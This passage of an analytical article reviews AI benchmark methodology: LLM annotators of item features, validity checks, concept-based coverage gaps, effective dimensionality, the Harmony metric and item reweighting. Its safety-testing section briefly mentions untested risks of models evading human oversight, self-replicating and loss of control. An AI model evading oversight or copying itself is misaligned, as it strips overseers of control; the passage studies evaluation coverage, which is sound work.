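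The results also depended on the prompt. Mistral-7B scored 15.9 on the scope of the evidence when it reasoned without an example and 53.1 with one example. Larger models varied less, but an evaluator should still settle on the annotator's prompt before rating anything and publish it with the ratings.

### Reading features whose true values are known

Human labels can be wrong, so a model's disagreement with them may reflect labelling errors. For optimization problems, a program can compute the true value of a feature, so any difference is the model's error. Da Ros, Di Gaspero and Roitero (2025), in *Behavior and Representation in Open-Weight Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization*, used this to test how well language models measure features. They took 1,341 instances of bin packing, graph colouring, job-shop scheduling and the knapsack problem from earlier instance space studies,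 and asked five open-weight models, with 3 to 120 billion parameters, for features of each instance.

The features had three levels of difficulty:

- Some values appear in the instance itself, such as the number of nodes in a graph.
- Some need a simple search or count, such as the weight of the heaviest item.
- Some need a longer calculation, such as the average number of connections per node.

An answer counted as accurate if it was within 1% of the true value. The models were reliable on the values stated in the instance and much worse on the other two groups. Larger models did clearly better on simple searches and counts, but only slightly better on the longer calculations.

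The researchers also presented every instance in three formats: a standard file format, ordinary sentences and something like program code. The true values were identical in all three, but the models' accuracy varied with the format, so their measurements were not stable under rewording. The standard file format was frequently the worst. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made the 3-billion-parameter model less accurate and the 70-billion-parameter model more accurate.

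The model families also failed in different ways. The Llama models always returned a number, even a wrong one, while the gpt-oss models often declined to answer on the longer calculations, and almost always did in some settings. Declining is more honest, but it leaves empty cells in the feature table. These would be concentrated in the features that are hardest to extract, so dropping the affected rows or columns would bias the map.

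These results probably understate what a good annotator could do today. The prompts told the models not to write code, whereas an evaluator would want a model to write a short program and run it. Da Ros and colleagues estimate that the models took between a thousand and a hundred thousand times as long as an ordinary program to produce the same values. It makes sense to use programs for anything they can count, and language models only for properties that no fixed rule captures. A program could measure word order in Hwang and colleagues' study, for example.

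Da Ros and colleagues also trained classifiers on the models' internal activations to choose an algorithm for each instance. These classifiers predicted about as well as ones that used traditional features. A model's activations may therefore contain information that helps predict algorithm performance even if the model reports the wrong average when asked. But activations are as hard to interpret as text embeddings when used as features for a map.

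### Whether the ratings measure what their names suggest

Agreement cannot establish validity, because annotators can share a misconception. Better evidence comes from checking whether a rating behaves as its definition implies.

ADeLe passes some checks of this kind. A higher demand should make success less likely, and 17 of the 18 scales correlated negatively with success among the items where that demand was dominant. Spatial reasoning was the exception, and Zhou and colleagues attribute this to how little their benchmarks test it. Ratings from models that agreed better with human annotators also predicted results better. The average AUC on familiar tasks was 0.838 with GPT-4o's ratings, 0.835 with DeepSeek-V3's and 0.803 with the small Llama model's.

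An annotator might form a single impression of how hard a question is and repeat it on all 18 scales. The supplement reports a test of this, in which GPT-4o gave each question one difficulty rating from 1 to 5. Predictions from that rating reached an AUC of 0.729, compared with 0.838 from the full set of demands, so the separate ratings contain information that an overall impression does not. Even so, a scale might not measure what its name says. A scale called "logical reasoning" could predict failure because it tracks the length of the solution, which would mislead a reader of the map.

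The most convincing check is to change the property while holding the others fixed. Kim and colleagues attempted this with their application scale. In the original benchmarks, questions that demand more application also tend to require more specialised knowledge, so the two effects are hard to separate. They had GPT-5.5 list the knowledge behind an existing question and write a new question that uses only that knowledge but demands more application. Automatic checks and human review left 287 new questions. In the matched sets, misapplied knowledge caused 37.3% of three Korean models' wrong answers on the original questions and 76.9% on the new ones.

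That is roughly what a valid application scale should produce. The size of the change is less certain, because the researchers mostly started from questions that at least two of the three models had got wrong, and kept only new questions that a weaker model also failed. Both rules affect which errors are counted. Still, ADeLe has 18 scales, and similar matched questions for each would be much stronger evidence than another comparison with human raters.

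Keeping ratings stable under rewording can also make them less able to predict results. Zhou and colleagues note that two similar phrasings of a question would typically get the same demand levels even if a model answers them differently. This is right for a measure of what the question demands, but it puts both phrasings at the same point on the map, so the ratings cannot explain why the model succeeds on one and fails on the other.

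### Exact features have limits too

Features that a program computes avoid annotator error, but they can fail the other checks. Two features in Da Ros and colleagues' study are perfectly repeatable but change when the same problem is written differently. The first is the number of connections that node 1 of a graph has, which can change when the nodes are renumbered, even though the colouring problem stays the same. The second is the average profit of the items in a knapsack problem. Multiplying every profit by ten multiplies this average by ten but does not change the best set of items to pack. An analyst can avoid this problem by choosing features such as graph density, which does not depend on how the nodes are numbered.

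Some structural features are estimates. Programs for black-box optimization can evaluate a function at chosen points but have no access to its formula, so analysts calculate the function's features from a sample of points. Suppose a function has a narrow valley that covers 1% of the area and traps some programs. A random sample of 100 points misses the valley with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 500 points, the probability falls below 1%. Features that depend on the valley can therefore differ widely between small samples of the same function.

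Fixing the random seed would make the program draw the same points and return the same value each time, but if the first sample missed the valley, so will every repeat. Similarly, a language model set to give nearly deterministic answers may repeat a rating exactly without being any more accurate. To measure the uncertainty, an analyst has to vary the seed, the sample or the wording and see how much the value changes.

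Features that can be measured exactly can also miss what determines performance. For example, two instances of the stable roommates problem can have a mutual attraction distance of zero even though only one has a stable matching.

### Where the two fields differ

The two fields differ clearly in repeatability and agreement between annotators. Two correct programs will compute the same slack for a timetable, so a map of timetables needs no correction for rating error. A map built on judged features needs one, and the available figures suggest errors large enough to remove useful features and blur the map. The problem is partly one of cost. Zhou and colleagues' collection required 289,944 ratings, and repeating them all with a second annotator would be expensive. But a second annotator could rate 500 items on all 18 scales with only 9,000 more ratings, which would give a usable estimate of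 the error on each scale.

Structural features and ratings differ less in their stability under rewording. A bad structural feature changes when the nodes are renumbered, much as a bad rating changes when the answer options are reordered. But an analyst can often prove that a structural feature won't change, while a rating can only be tested on reworded items. The tester first has to judge whether the new wording leaves the difficulty unchanged.

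Algorithm testing has no built-in advantage over AI evaluation in validity. In both fields, researchers have to guess which properties matter, measure them, and check on new items whether they account for the results. Algorithm testers can investigate a failure more easily, though, because they can rule out measurement error. If two networks have nearly identical features, computed exactly, but different results, the list of features is incomplete or the results are noisy. When two questions have the same ratings but different results, the ratings may also be wrong, and an evaluator cannot tell which explanation applies without repeat ratings.

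## Finding untested regions in language-model benchmarks

Any claim about coverage has to answer the question "relative to what?" Neelofar and Aleti compared each driving suite with a boundary estimated from the suite's own scenarios. For a language-model suite, there are at least four candidates for the reference set, the collection of things that the suite could have tested:

| Reference set | Example | What stays out of sight |
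|---|---|---|
| A list of abilities or risks | ADeLe's 18 scales | Anything its writers left out |
| A dictionary of concepts | Patterns found inside a language model | Anything the model does not represent |
| Real user requests | Logged conversations with chatbots | Uses that are new, rare or missing from the log |
| Existing benchmarks | The scores on a public leaderboard | Anything that none of them tests |

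Whether a suite appears to have untested regions can depend on what it is compared with. An all-English suite could have items at every level of all 18 ADeLe scales, because none of the scales concerns the language of the question. It would also look complete compared with other English benchmarks. Its lack of Portuguese items would show up in a comparison with a log in which a tenth of the requests were in Portuguese, or with a concept dictionary that had an entry for Portuguese text.

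### Concepts found inside a model

*Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, by Maty Bohacek and colleagues, takes its reference set from a model's internal activity. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. People can rarely name what a single number means. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rebuild these activations from a much larger set of patterns while using only a few at a time. Many of the patterns match a recognisable topic or type of text. Another language model reads the passages in which a pattern is strongest and labels it, for example as "coding errors". Each pattern counts as one concept, which gives about 65,500 concepts for Llama 3.1 8B and about 16,400 for Gemma 2 2B.

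For each concept *c* and benchmark, Bohacek and colleagues calculate two scores:

$$\text{coverage}_c = \frac{\sum_i s_{c,i}}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c'}\sum_i s_{c',i}}, \qquad \text{performance}_c = \frac{\sum_i m_i\, s_{c,i}}{\sum_i s_{c,i}}$$

Here $s_{c,i}$ is the concept's average activation over the text of item *i*, $m_i$ is the model's score on that item from 0 to 1, and *K* is the number of concepts. A coverage of 1 means the benchmark activates the concept as much as it activates the average concept. Performance is the average of the model's scores, weighted by the concept's activation on each item. If a concept has an activation of 3 on an item the model gets right and 1 on an item it gets wrong, its performance is 0.75. Both coverage and performance are then averaged over benchmarks, so a small benchmark counts as much as a large one. A concept with coverage near zero is missing from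 the suite and counts as a benchmark gap, while one with performance near zero is a model gap.

The researchers applied the method to five open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The main suite had ten benchmarks of factual accuracy, mathematics, reasoning and social bias. With Llama's dictionary, most concepts had low coverage and a few had high coverage. Discussions of English Premier League football were among the ten best-covered concepts. The suite missed 314 concepts entirely, including "Regulatory classification and compliance requirements" and several about an AI explaining its own limitations or asking for more information.

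The most convincing gaps are the ones that Bohacek and colleagues checked against the benchmarks. SWE-Bench, which asks models to fix bugs in real software, had very low coverage of compilation and computer security, and none of the twelve projects it draws on is a compiler or a security tool. Low scores for certain pairs of concepts suggested that MMLU had no questions on the Arab Spring or the Cuban Missile Crisis, and a keyword search and a manual review confirmed this.

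Other reported gaps may come from the method itself. In the main analysis, activations come from the question text, not the model's answer. A concept such as "The assistant needs to explain its limitations or capabilities" presumably activates mostly when an assistant is speaking, so its absence from a set of exam questions isn't surprising. Labels can also be misleading. With the dictionary for a DeepSeek model, the missing concepts included "mathematical reasoning and trigonometry", although the suite contains MATH, a large collection of competition problems. That concept probably activates on something narrower than its label suggests.

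Bohacek and colleagues warn that the method can only report gaps for concepts in the dictionary, so it misses any subject that the model does not represent at all. This limitation matters because a model is likely to do badly on such subjects. The dictionary also contains many concepts that a given benchmark has no reason to test. When Gemini 2.5 Flash judged which concepts were relevant to which benchmarks, it picked 53.1% of Gemma's concepts for Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, but only 30.7% of Llama's. The list of concepts relevant to a benchmark therefore depends on which model's dictionary the evaluator uses.

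### Model gaps and the evidence for them

Llama performed best on concepts related to coding and to being helpful, and worst on concepts like politely rejecting inappropriate requests, keeping professional boundaries, historical dates and cooking times. Bohacek and colleagues connect this with sycophancy, the tendency of models to please the user. But a low score on a concept means only that Llama got the wrong answer on items whose wording activated it. The ten benchmarks hardly test refusals, so the low score for rejecting requests doesn't show that Llama is bad at refusing.

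The number of model gaps is suspiciously large. The researchers report more than 8,000 for Llama and more than 10,000 for Gemma, which is about 62% of Gemma's labelled concepts. They define a model gap as a concept on which the model's performance is close to zero, so the model must fail almost every item where the concept is active. Most of these concepts are probably active on very few items, so one or two wrong answers are enough to produce a gap. For three of the other models, the examples come only from concepts with at least 50 items across five benchmarks, and it would make sense to apply that filter to all the results.

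To validate their method, Bohacek and colleagues compared the gaps it found with those found by AutoDetect, a system in which language models write increasingly difficult questions to find another model's weaknesses. For Llama, their method flagged 115 of 116 categories, including 42 of the 43 that AutoDetect had found weak and all 73 that it had not. For Gemma, it flagged all 116. The overlap with AutoDetect is therefore weak evidence for the method, because flagging every category would recover any list of weaknesses. The comparison with garak, a tool that probes models for vulnerabilities, has the same problem, since the method flagged 9 of 11 categories for Llama and all 11 for Gemma.

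An experiment with names is closer to what is needed. Qwen3-4B performed poorly on the concept "Foreign languages, names", so the researchers wrote a logic problem about two people and ran it ten times without names and ten times with the names Omar and Mahmoud. The model was right 80% of the time without the names and 30% with them. With so few runs, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The experiment also used only one problem and had no version with English names, so the drop could come from adding any names at all. A few dozen problems, each with no names, English names and Arabic names, would settle this with little compute.

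The scores are fairly stable. Over 100 repetitions that each left out a random fifth of the items, the standard deviation for Llama was 0.014 for performance and 0.025 for coverage. An error of 0.025 is small for a concept with average coverage, but less so for the concepts near zero that are of interest when looking for gaps. Repeating the analysis also can't correct for question difficulty. Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge that a concept may score badly only because it tends to appear in hard questions.

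They also analysed Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers to their own requests, but they treated it as one more benchmark. The site would be more useful as the reference set. An evaluator could calculate each concept's coverage in the logged requests and in a suite, then look for concepts that are common in the requests but rare in the suite. This would remove most of the irrelevant concepts. The results would still depend on whose requests were logged, and the log would contain little about uses people have only just begun to try.

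### Demands that benchmarks make

ADeLe's scales provide a much shorter reference set, which people can read in full. Zhou and colleagues plotted how many items in each of their 20 benchmarks fall at each demand level. They checked whether each benchmark was sensitive and specific. A sensitive benchmark has items that cover a good range of levels on the ability it claims to test, and a specific benchmark has items that do not demand other abilities.

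Both faults were common. The Civil Service Examination benchmark is meant to test logical reasoning, but its items also make considerable demands on almost every other ability. LiveBench's reasoning tasks, which are meant to test logical and spatial reasoning, have a similar profile. A wrong answer on either benchmark could therefore come from a lack of knowledge or a misread question. TimeQA, TimeDial and three others make uniformly low demands, which suggests they may be too easy. Zhou and colleagues also fault TimeQA, TimeDial and TempReason for a narrow range of demands in temporal reasoning, but ADeLe has no scale for temporal reasoning, so the profiles are only indirect evidence of this.

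Most of the scales have plenty of items at middle levels across the collection. Items on modelling other minds and spatial reasoning are scarce, and few items make high demands on verbal expression. The filter against subjective items may partly explain the lack of items demanding verbal expression, since open-ended writing tasks are more likely to be subjective. The best models succeed on a fair share of items at level 5, so the collection can't be used to find the level at which they would fail.

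A separate histogram for each scale cannot reveal missing combinations. A suite might have hard knowledge questions and hard logic questions, but none that is hard in both ways. With six levels on each of 18 scales, there are about 100 trillion possible combinations, far too many for a suite to cover. Checking pairs of scales is manageable, because there are only 153 pairs, each with 36 combinations of levels. These can be tabulated from the existing ratings, and the tables would complement an instance space map, which can place different combinations at the same point.

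### How many things a suite measures

Other researchers start from scores and leave the questions out of it. If two benchmarks always rank models in the same order, running the second tells an evaluator little about which model is better. Effective dimensionality extends this idea to a whole suite. Take the table of correlations between *k* benchmarks and calculate its eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_k$, which measure how much of the variation in scores lies along each independent direction. Then

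$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

For *k* benchmarks, $d_{\text{eff}}$ equals *k* if they are uncorrelated and 1 if they are perfectly correlated. For two benchmarks with correlation *r*, the correlation matrix has eigenvalues 1 + *r* and 1 − *r*, so $d_{\text{eff}}$ is 2/(1 + *r*²). A correlation of 0.5 gives 1.6, and a correlation of 0.96 gives 1.04.

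In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) calculated this for 22 benchmarks. The six scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard amount to 1.7 dimensions across 4,576 models. Two of the six, BBH and MMLU-Pro, correlate at 0.96. Removing MMLU-Pro changes the number of dimensions by less than 0.02, compared with 0.30 for removing IFEval, a test of following instructions.

The topics that a benchmark's designers list are a poor guide to how many dimensions its results have. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models can call software functions correctly, has 20 categories but only 1.5 dimensions. MMLU-Pro has 14 subjects, from physics to the humanities, but only 1.1 dimensions. BigCodeBench, a set of practical programming tasks, has 28.9, but that figure is inflated because right-or-wrong results contain a lot of noise that looks like extra dimensions. Only eight of its directions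 stood out from shuffled data, and only two or three reappeared reliably when Sha and Zhao split the models into random halves.

Sha and Zhao found that a sample of 100 BigCodeBench tasks that all used the same software library had about 18 dimensions, while a sample spread over seven libraries had about 19. The features they could observe (shared libraries and differences in difficulty and solution length) explained only 10.6% of the variation in how closely the results on two tasks agreed. An instance space map with these features as its axes would therefore show very little of why models succeed on different tasks. Ratings of the reasoning that each task requires might do better, but nobody has tried them on this benchmark.

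### The stereological theory

Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, goes further and asks how much two models with the same scores could still differ. The theory borrows from stereology, the study of what flat slices or projections reveal about a solid body. Wang treats a model's capabilities as a shape in a space with many dimensions, and each benchmark as a measurement of the shape's width in one direction. The effective dimensionality then indicates how many independent directions a suite measures:

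| Suite | Benchmarks or categories | All models | Top half by average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard, version 2 | 6 | 1.88 | 2.86 |
| Both versions of that leaderboard | 12 | 2.11 | 4.80 |
| LiveBench | 7 | 2.63 | 4.74 |

The figures rise in the top half partly because selecting strong models removes much of the difference in general ability, which otherwise dominates. Random error also makes up more of the remaining differences. The top half of LiveBench contains only 19 models, and Sha and Zhao's formula gives about 5.1 dimensions for entirely random scores from 19 models on seven tests. The observed 4.74 is so close to this that we can infer little about LiveBench from it. The figure for the 12-benchmark suite is much further from its random value of 11.1.

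These figures also imply that a two-dimensional map of the 12-benchmark suite can account for at most 65% of the variation in the stronger models' standardised scores. The eigenvalues add up to 12 and their squares to 12²/4.80 = 30, so the two largest can add up to at most √60, or about 7.7. A two-dimensional map would account for more of the variation in a mixture of weak and strong models, where one general direction dominates.

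For models with the same scores, Wang proves that the remaining difference in the measured directions is at most

$$\varepsilon + C R\, m^{-1/(d_{\text{eff}}-1)}$$

where *m* is the number of benchmarks, *R* is the radius of a ball that contains all the shapes, ε is the measurement error and *C* is a factor that varies slowly with *m*. Ignoring the error and that slow change, halving the limit takes $2^{d_{\text{eff}}-1}$ times as many benchmarks. With five dimensions that is 16 times as many, so an evaluator with 12 benchmarks would need 192. In directions that no benchmark measures, the difference can be as large as 2*R*, however precisely the suite measures everything else.

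The formula shows how quickly the limit shrinks, but Wang's estimates of the limit are not much use. For the 12-benchmark suite, Wang puts the limit at 27.6 units, 385 times the gap between the top two models. Yet *R* is 7.30 for that suite, so no two shapes can be more than 14.6 apart even without any tests. The estimates for the other two suites also exceed 2*R*. A simpler experiment in the same paper is more persuasive. Wang split the 12 benchmarks into two random halves 500 times, and in 92% of the splits the two halves had different top models. Many of the models have similar scores, so noise must explain some of these differences, but the result is a good reason not to take first place on six benchmarks very seriously.

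Wang also reports that 7 of the 12 benchmarks are enough for 90% coverage, meaning that they account for 90% of the variation in all 12 benchmarks' scores. This measures how much an evaluator would lose by dropping the other five, but not how much of what matters the 12 cover. Choosing the seven carefully made little difference to the ranking. Seven benchmarks chosen by Wang's algorithm on early models preserved eight of the top ten among later models, compared with an average of 7.7 for seven chosen at random.

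### Overlap that comes from the format of the questions

Correlations between benchmark scores may reflect question format instead of subject matter. Wu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild*, compared 89 benchmarks using results from 32 models. Scores on almost all the benchmarks were highly correlated, and the correlations were highest between benchmarks from the same family or with the same question format. Scores on MMLU's history questions correlated more strongly with scores on its chemistry questions than with scores on another history benchmark. Using text embeddings to compare the questions' meaning didn't separate the subjects well either, since the similarities stayed between about 0.1 and 0.4 whether or not two benchmarks shared a category.

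Wu and colleagues propose a third measure, based on perplexity, which is high when a model gives a low probability to the word that comes next in a text. They search billions of words of ordinary web text for the words whose perplexity best predicts the 32 models' scores on a benchmark, and call these words the benchmark's signature. Two benchmarks overlap if the models that have high perplexity on one signature also have high perplexity on the other. By this measure, the average correlation was 0.285 between benchmarks with the same purpose and 0.105 between those with different purposes. Mathematics and logic overlapped at 0.21, and coding overlapped least with other areas.

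The method removes the effect of question format, but 32 models are very few for a search that starts with 8.45 billion candidate words. If that many candidates were random and independent, the best of them would still have a correlation above 0.8 with any set of 32 scores. Signatures that contain such accidental matches would overlap less than they should, making benchmarks look more distinct than they are. Wu and colleagues report that the method also works on models left out of the search, which is somewhat reassuring.

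### Why redundancy cannot reveal what is missing

The correlations between 12 English benchmarks are the same whether or not any of the models understands Portuguese, so neither the correlations nor a breakdown of the individual results can reveal that Portuguese is untested. In Wang's theory, Portuguese would be one of the directions that no benchmark measures.

In Wang's figures, a set of 31 benchmarks that also covers areas such as agents and images has 7.12 dimensions across 49 leading models. Part of the increase over 4.80 may come from using different models, but the wider range of tests is probably the main reason. An evaluator with only the 12-benchmark suite would have had to think of testing coding agents, because the suite's scores could not have shown that they were missing.

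Low dimensionality in a suite's scores isn't evidence of a gap. The tests may measure the same things, or models that are better at one thing may also be better at most others. To find out which, an evaluator has to add a test of something new and see whether it ranks the models differently.

Redundant tests can still be worth keeping. Suppose ten models score between 90% and 99% on one test and between 20% and 29% on another, in the same order. The rank correlation is 1, so the second test adds nothing to the ranking, but without it evaluators would not know that all ten models fail most of its items. Correlations also depend on which models are compared, so a test that is redundant for one group may be needed for another. Among 188 well-known models in Sha and Zhao's data, those with higher MATH scores tended to have lower scores on MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories (a correlation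 of −0.64). Across all 4,576 models, the correlation was about +0.5.

### Maps of safety tests

Researchers have applied two of these approaches to safety. In *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) mapped prompts from five publicly available safety benchmarks in two dimensions. They converted the prompts into text embeddings, compressed these with the nonlinear method UMAP and grouped the points into six clusters. GPT-4 named the clusters using a few prompts from each and one benchmark's list of harms. The names included hate, self-harm, illegal weapons, privacy and criminal planning. Coverage was uneven, as GretelAI concentrated on privacy and WildGuardMix on self-harm.

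This map only looks like an instance space. It contains no results from models, so it can't show where any model is unsafe, and its axes have no stated meaning. UMAP also distorts distances, which makes the size of a blank area hard to interpret. GretelAI and WildGuardMix, the two benchmarks with distinctive positions, also have the longest prompts, typically more than 700 characters compared with 55 to 136 in the other three. Style may therefore explain part of the separation. Bennion and colleagues acknowledge this confound, along with a probable Western bias in how the benchmarks define harm. The map also can't reveal a harm that all five benchmarks omit, because that harm would have no cluster and leave no visible gap.

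A list of capabilities written independently of the benchmarks can show what they fail to test. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used the Code of Practice for the European Union's AI Act. The Code lists capabilities and tendencies that developers of the most powerful models should assess. The study used a language model to compare this list with 194,955 questions from six benchmarks, including MMLU and TruthfulQA. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to make things up, and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, replicate itself or develop AI autonomously.

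The two percentages depend heavily on how the judging model applied the categories, since almost any factual question can count as a test of making things up. The zeros are more reliable, but they come from six question-and-answer benchmarks, a format poorly suited to testing whether a model can copy itself to another computer. Prandi and colleagues also left out some specialised tests that developers use, including SecureBio, a biosecurity test on which their own survey found that both OpenAI and Anthropic report results. The study therefore supports its narrower conclusion that widely used public benchmarks are not enough on their own to assess these risks.

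Evidence about loss of control exists outside such benchmarks. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review published after *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), describes the evidence on the relevant capabilities and tendencies as scattered and unevenly evaluated. A fuller map of safety testing would need to include experiments in which models act over many steps, but these experiments are harder to describe with a common set of features than multiple-choice questions are.

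## Finding failures that an average conceals

To find a hidden failure in existing results, an evaluator has to sort the items so that the failures fall into the same group, and then check whether chance could explain the group's low score.

### How a suite's contents set the weights

Suppose group *g* contains $n_g$ of a suite's *N* items, and a model gets a share $a_g$ of them right. The aggregate score is

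$$\sum_g \frac{n_g}{N}\,a_g$$

so each group counts in proportion to its number of items, which may reflect nothing more than which questions were easy to collect. If a share $u_g$ of a user's requests belongs to group *g*, that user should expect a score of $\sum_g u_g a_g$ instead. The difference is

$$\sum_g \left(u_g-\frac{n_g}{N}\right)a_g$$

This is zero if the user's shares match the suite's, or if the model does equally well on every group. Neither was true for model A in the opening 80/20 example.

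A biology tutor and a legal assistant need different weights, so giving every group the same weight doesn't solve the problem. In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) argues that evaluators should assess reliability for specified users and conditions of use. Zhao also distinguishes testing to discover faults from testing to assess reliability. A test that represents a user's real requests may turn up fewer unknown faults, but it gives better evidence of how the model will perform for that user. Items written to fill an empty region of a map help uncover faults, but adding them to the suite changes its average. Evaluators should therefore report the results on these items separately or weight them by how often such items occur in use.

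### Harmony, a measure of uneven performance

Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose publishing a second number beside a benchmark's accuracy. They call it Harmony and intend it to be high when a model does about equally well on all of a benchmark's subdomains. If subdomain *i* contains a share $w_i$ of the items, the model's accuracy on it is $a_i$ and its overall accuracy is μ, then

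$$K_i = e^{-\left(\frac{a_i-\mu}{b}\right)^2}, \qquad p_i = \frac{w_iK_i}{\sum_j w_jK_j}, \qquad H = -\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i\log p_i$$

*K<sub>i</sub>* is 1 when a subdomain's accuracy equals the overall accuracy and decreases as the difference between them grows. The width *b*, which controls how fast *K<sub>i</sub>* decreases, is 1.48 times the median distance of the subdomain accuracies from their median, with a minimum of 0.02. *H* is the entropy of the *p<sub>i</sub>*, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and is 1 when all *k* values are equal.

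A few constructed cases show how the formula behaves with two subdomains:

| Sizes | Accuracies | Harmony |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 90% and 40% | 0.39 |
| 80% and 20% | 80% and 80% | 0.72 |
| 50% and 50% | 90% and 50% | 1.00 |

The first two rows are models A and B from the opening example. Harmony correctly rates B as more even, but B scores well below 1 despite being perfectly even, because Harmony also penalises unequal group sizes. The result in the third row is worse. Uzunoğlu and colleagues use 90% in microbiology and 50% in plant biology as an example of an average that describes neither subject, but their formula gives this case a perfect score when the groups are the same size, because both accuracies are equally far from the mean.

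In many cases, the size of the gaps also doesn't affect the result, because *b* grows with them. Three equal subdomains with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% have a Harmony of 0.98, and so do three with accuracies of 40%, 70% and 100%. A high Harmony therefore doesn't rule out a hidden failure, and an evaluator who has calculated it already has the subdomain accuracies, which are more informative.

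### How the subdomains are found

Uzunoğlu and colleagues don't use a benchmark's own headings. For each question, they take the probabilities that the model gives to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), averaged over the positions in the correct answer. They call two questions similar if the resulting distributions, *P* and *Q*, are close:

$$S = e^{-\frac{\tau}{2}\left[D(P\|Q)+D(Q\|P)\right]}$$

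*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another, and τ is a scaling factor. A clustering program then divides the questions into 2 to 20 groups, using whichever number makes the groups most compact.

On high-school questions from MMLU, the groups matched the real subjects with an adjusted Rand index of 0.55, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is what chance would produce. Grouping by ordinary text embeddings reached 0.47. The method recovers subjects fairly well, but it still groups many questions with those from other subjects.

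The groups also depend on the model. Among models of the same family, the correlation between their similarity scores for pairs of questions averaged 0.58, and it was only 0.24 on the StrategyQA benchmark. Uzunoğlu and colleagues consider this appropriate, because a benchmark can be reliable for one model and unreliable for another. But it makes models harder to compare, because their Harmony scores on the same benchmark may be based on different subdomains.

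### What Harmony showed on 19 benchmarks

The study covers 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and 36 models from the Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, Phi-3 and OLMo 2 families. Uzunoğlu and colleagues calculate the mean and variance of each benchmark's Harmony across the models, and treat a high mean with a low variance as a sign that the benchmark's average can be trusted. Their main example of an unbalanced benchmark is ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Its questions on biological concepts outweigh those on geography, physics, chemistry and environmental science, so a model that is good at biology can beat one that scores more evenly across subjects.

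One test of whether low Harmony matters removed questions that were very similar to others and recalculated the scores. Accuracy stayed about the same on high-Harmony benchmarks and often changed significantly on low-Harmony ones. However, the test removed more questions from benchmarks with lower Harmony. By its formula, a benchmark with a Harmony of 0.95 loses about 6% of its questions and one with 0.5 loses about 24%. Larger cuts would tend to change accuracy more whatever the Harmony, so removing the same share from every benchmark would be a fairer test.

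Harmony rose with model size in the Gemma and OLMo families but fell in the Qwen and Llama families. When the researchers followed two OLMo models through training, Harmony dipped and then rose steadily, while accuracy improved only slightly. If the subdomains are sound, the two models' performance was becoming more even across them, and this barely showed in the aggregate score.

### Reweighting items can change the ranking

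Researchers had noticed earlier that a higher average score can hide worse results on some items. In 2021, Zhong and colleagues found in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* that the language model BERT-Large did worse than the much smaller BERT-Mini on at least 1–4% of items in three datasets, although BERT-Large had higher overall accuracy.

In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues at Microsoft (2024) studied how much the choice of weights affects comparisons between models. They used four benchmarks, which cover logical inference, everyday events, common sense and news summaries. To test whether the prompts were related, they first shuffled each model's results among them, which keeps the model's average the same but destroys any pattern shared between prompts. The real results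 contained more such patterns than the shuffled ones.

They then grouped prompts on which models had similar results and tried several weightings. One kept only the most typical prompt in each group, another favoured prompts close to it, and a third favoured prompts far from it. Scores shifted by up to 10%, and models moved up to five places in a ranking of 14.

The study also gave every prompt a random weight, which should have much less effect. For a model that is right on 80% of the 1,200 test prompts in ANLI, the inference benchmark, random weights would typically move the score by only about 1.2 percentage points, because the increases and decreases mostly cancel. Shifts near 10% probably require weights that favour related prompts together, or so few prompts that chance has a larger effect. None of the weightings describes a real user, so the study shows that rankings can depend on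 the mix of items, but not which ranking anyone should use.

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a Google DeepMind benchmark of tasks that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. It reports results for 18 models on 544 prompts, grouped into 136 families of four closely related versions. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently.

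The stricter score counts a family only if all 16 answers are right, four for each version, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. This score is bound to be lower, but the size of the drop shows how errors are spread across families. If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, only 0.97<sup>16</sup>, or about 61%, of families would pass. Far more did, so the errors must be concentrated in a minority of families. These five models also solved every family at least once, so they could do the tasks but repeatedly made errors on the same ones.

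Kelly and colleagues defined their categories before writing the final prompts. They collected widely shared social-media posts about models failing at elementary tasks, expanded the collection to 500 pilot prompts and clustered those by the skills they required. This produced 23 categories, 20 of which have prompts in the exam. The exam has 52 prompts on following strict instructions but only eight on causal and counterfactual reasoning, so a model that failed only those eight would still score 98.5%.

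*Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers on the exam. Misjudged positions, directions or paths made up 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects another 23%. These shares depend partly on how many visual prompts the exam contains. Only the 316 of 544 prompts that include an image can produce a visual error, so they account for at least 73% of the wrong answers and the 228 text prompts for at most 27%. Models therefore went wrong about twice as often per image prompt as per text prompt, or somewhat more, which is a real difference but smaller than the 73% figure suggests. Extra reasoning time also helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols.

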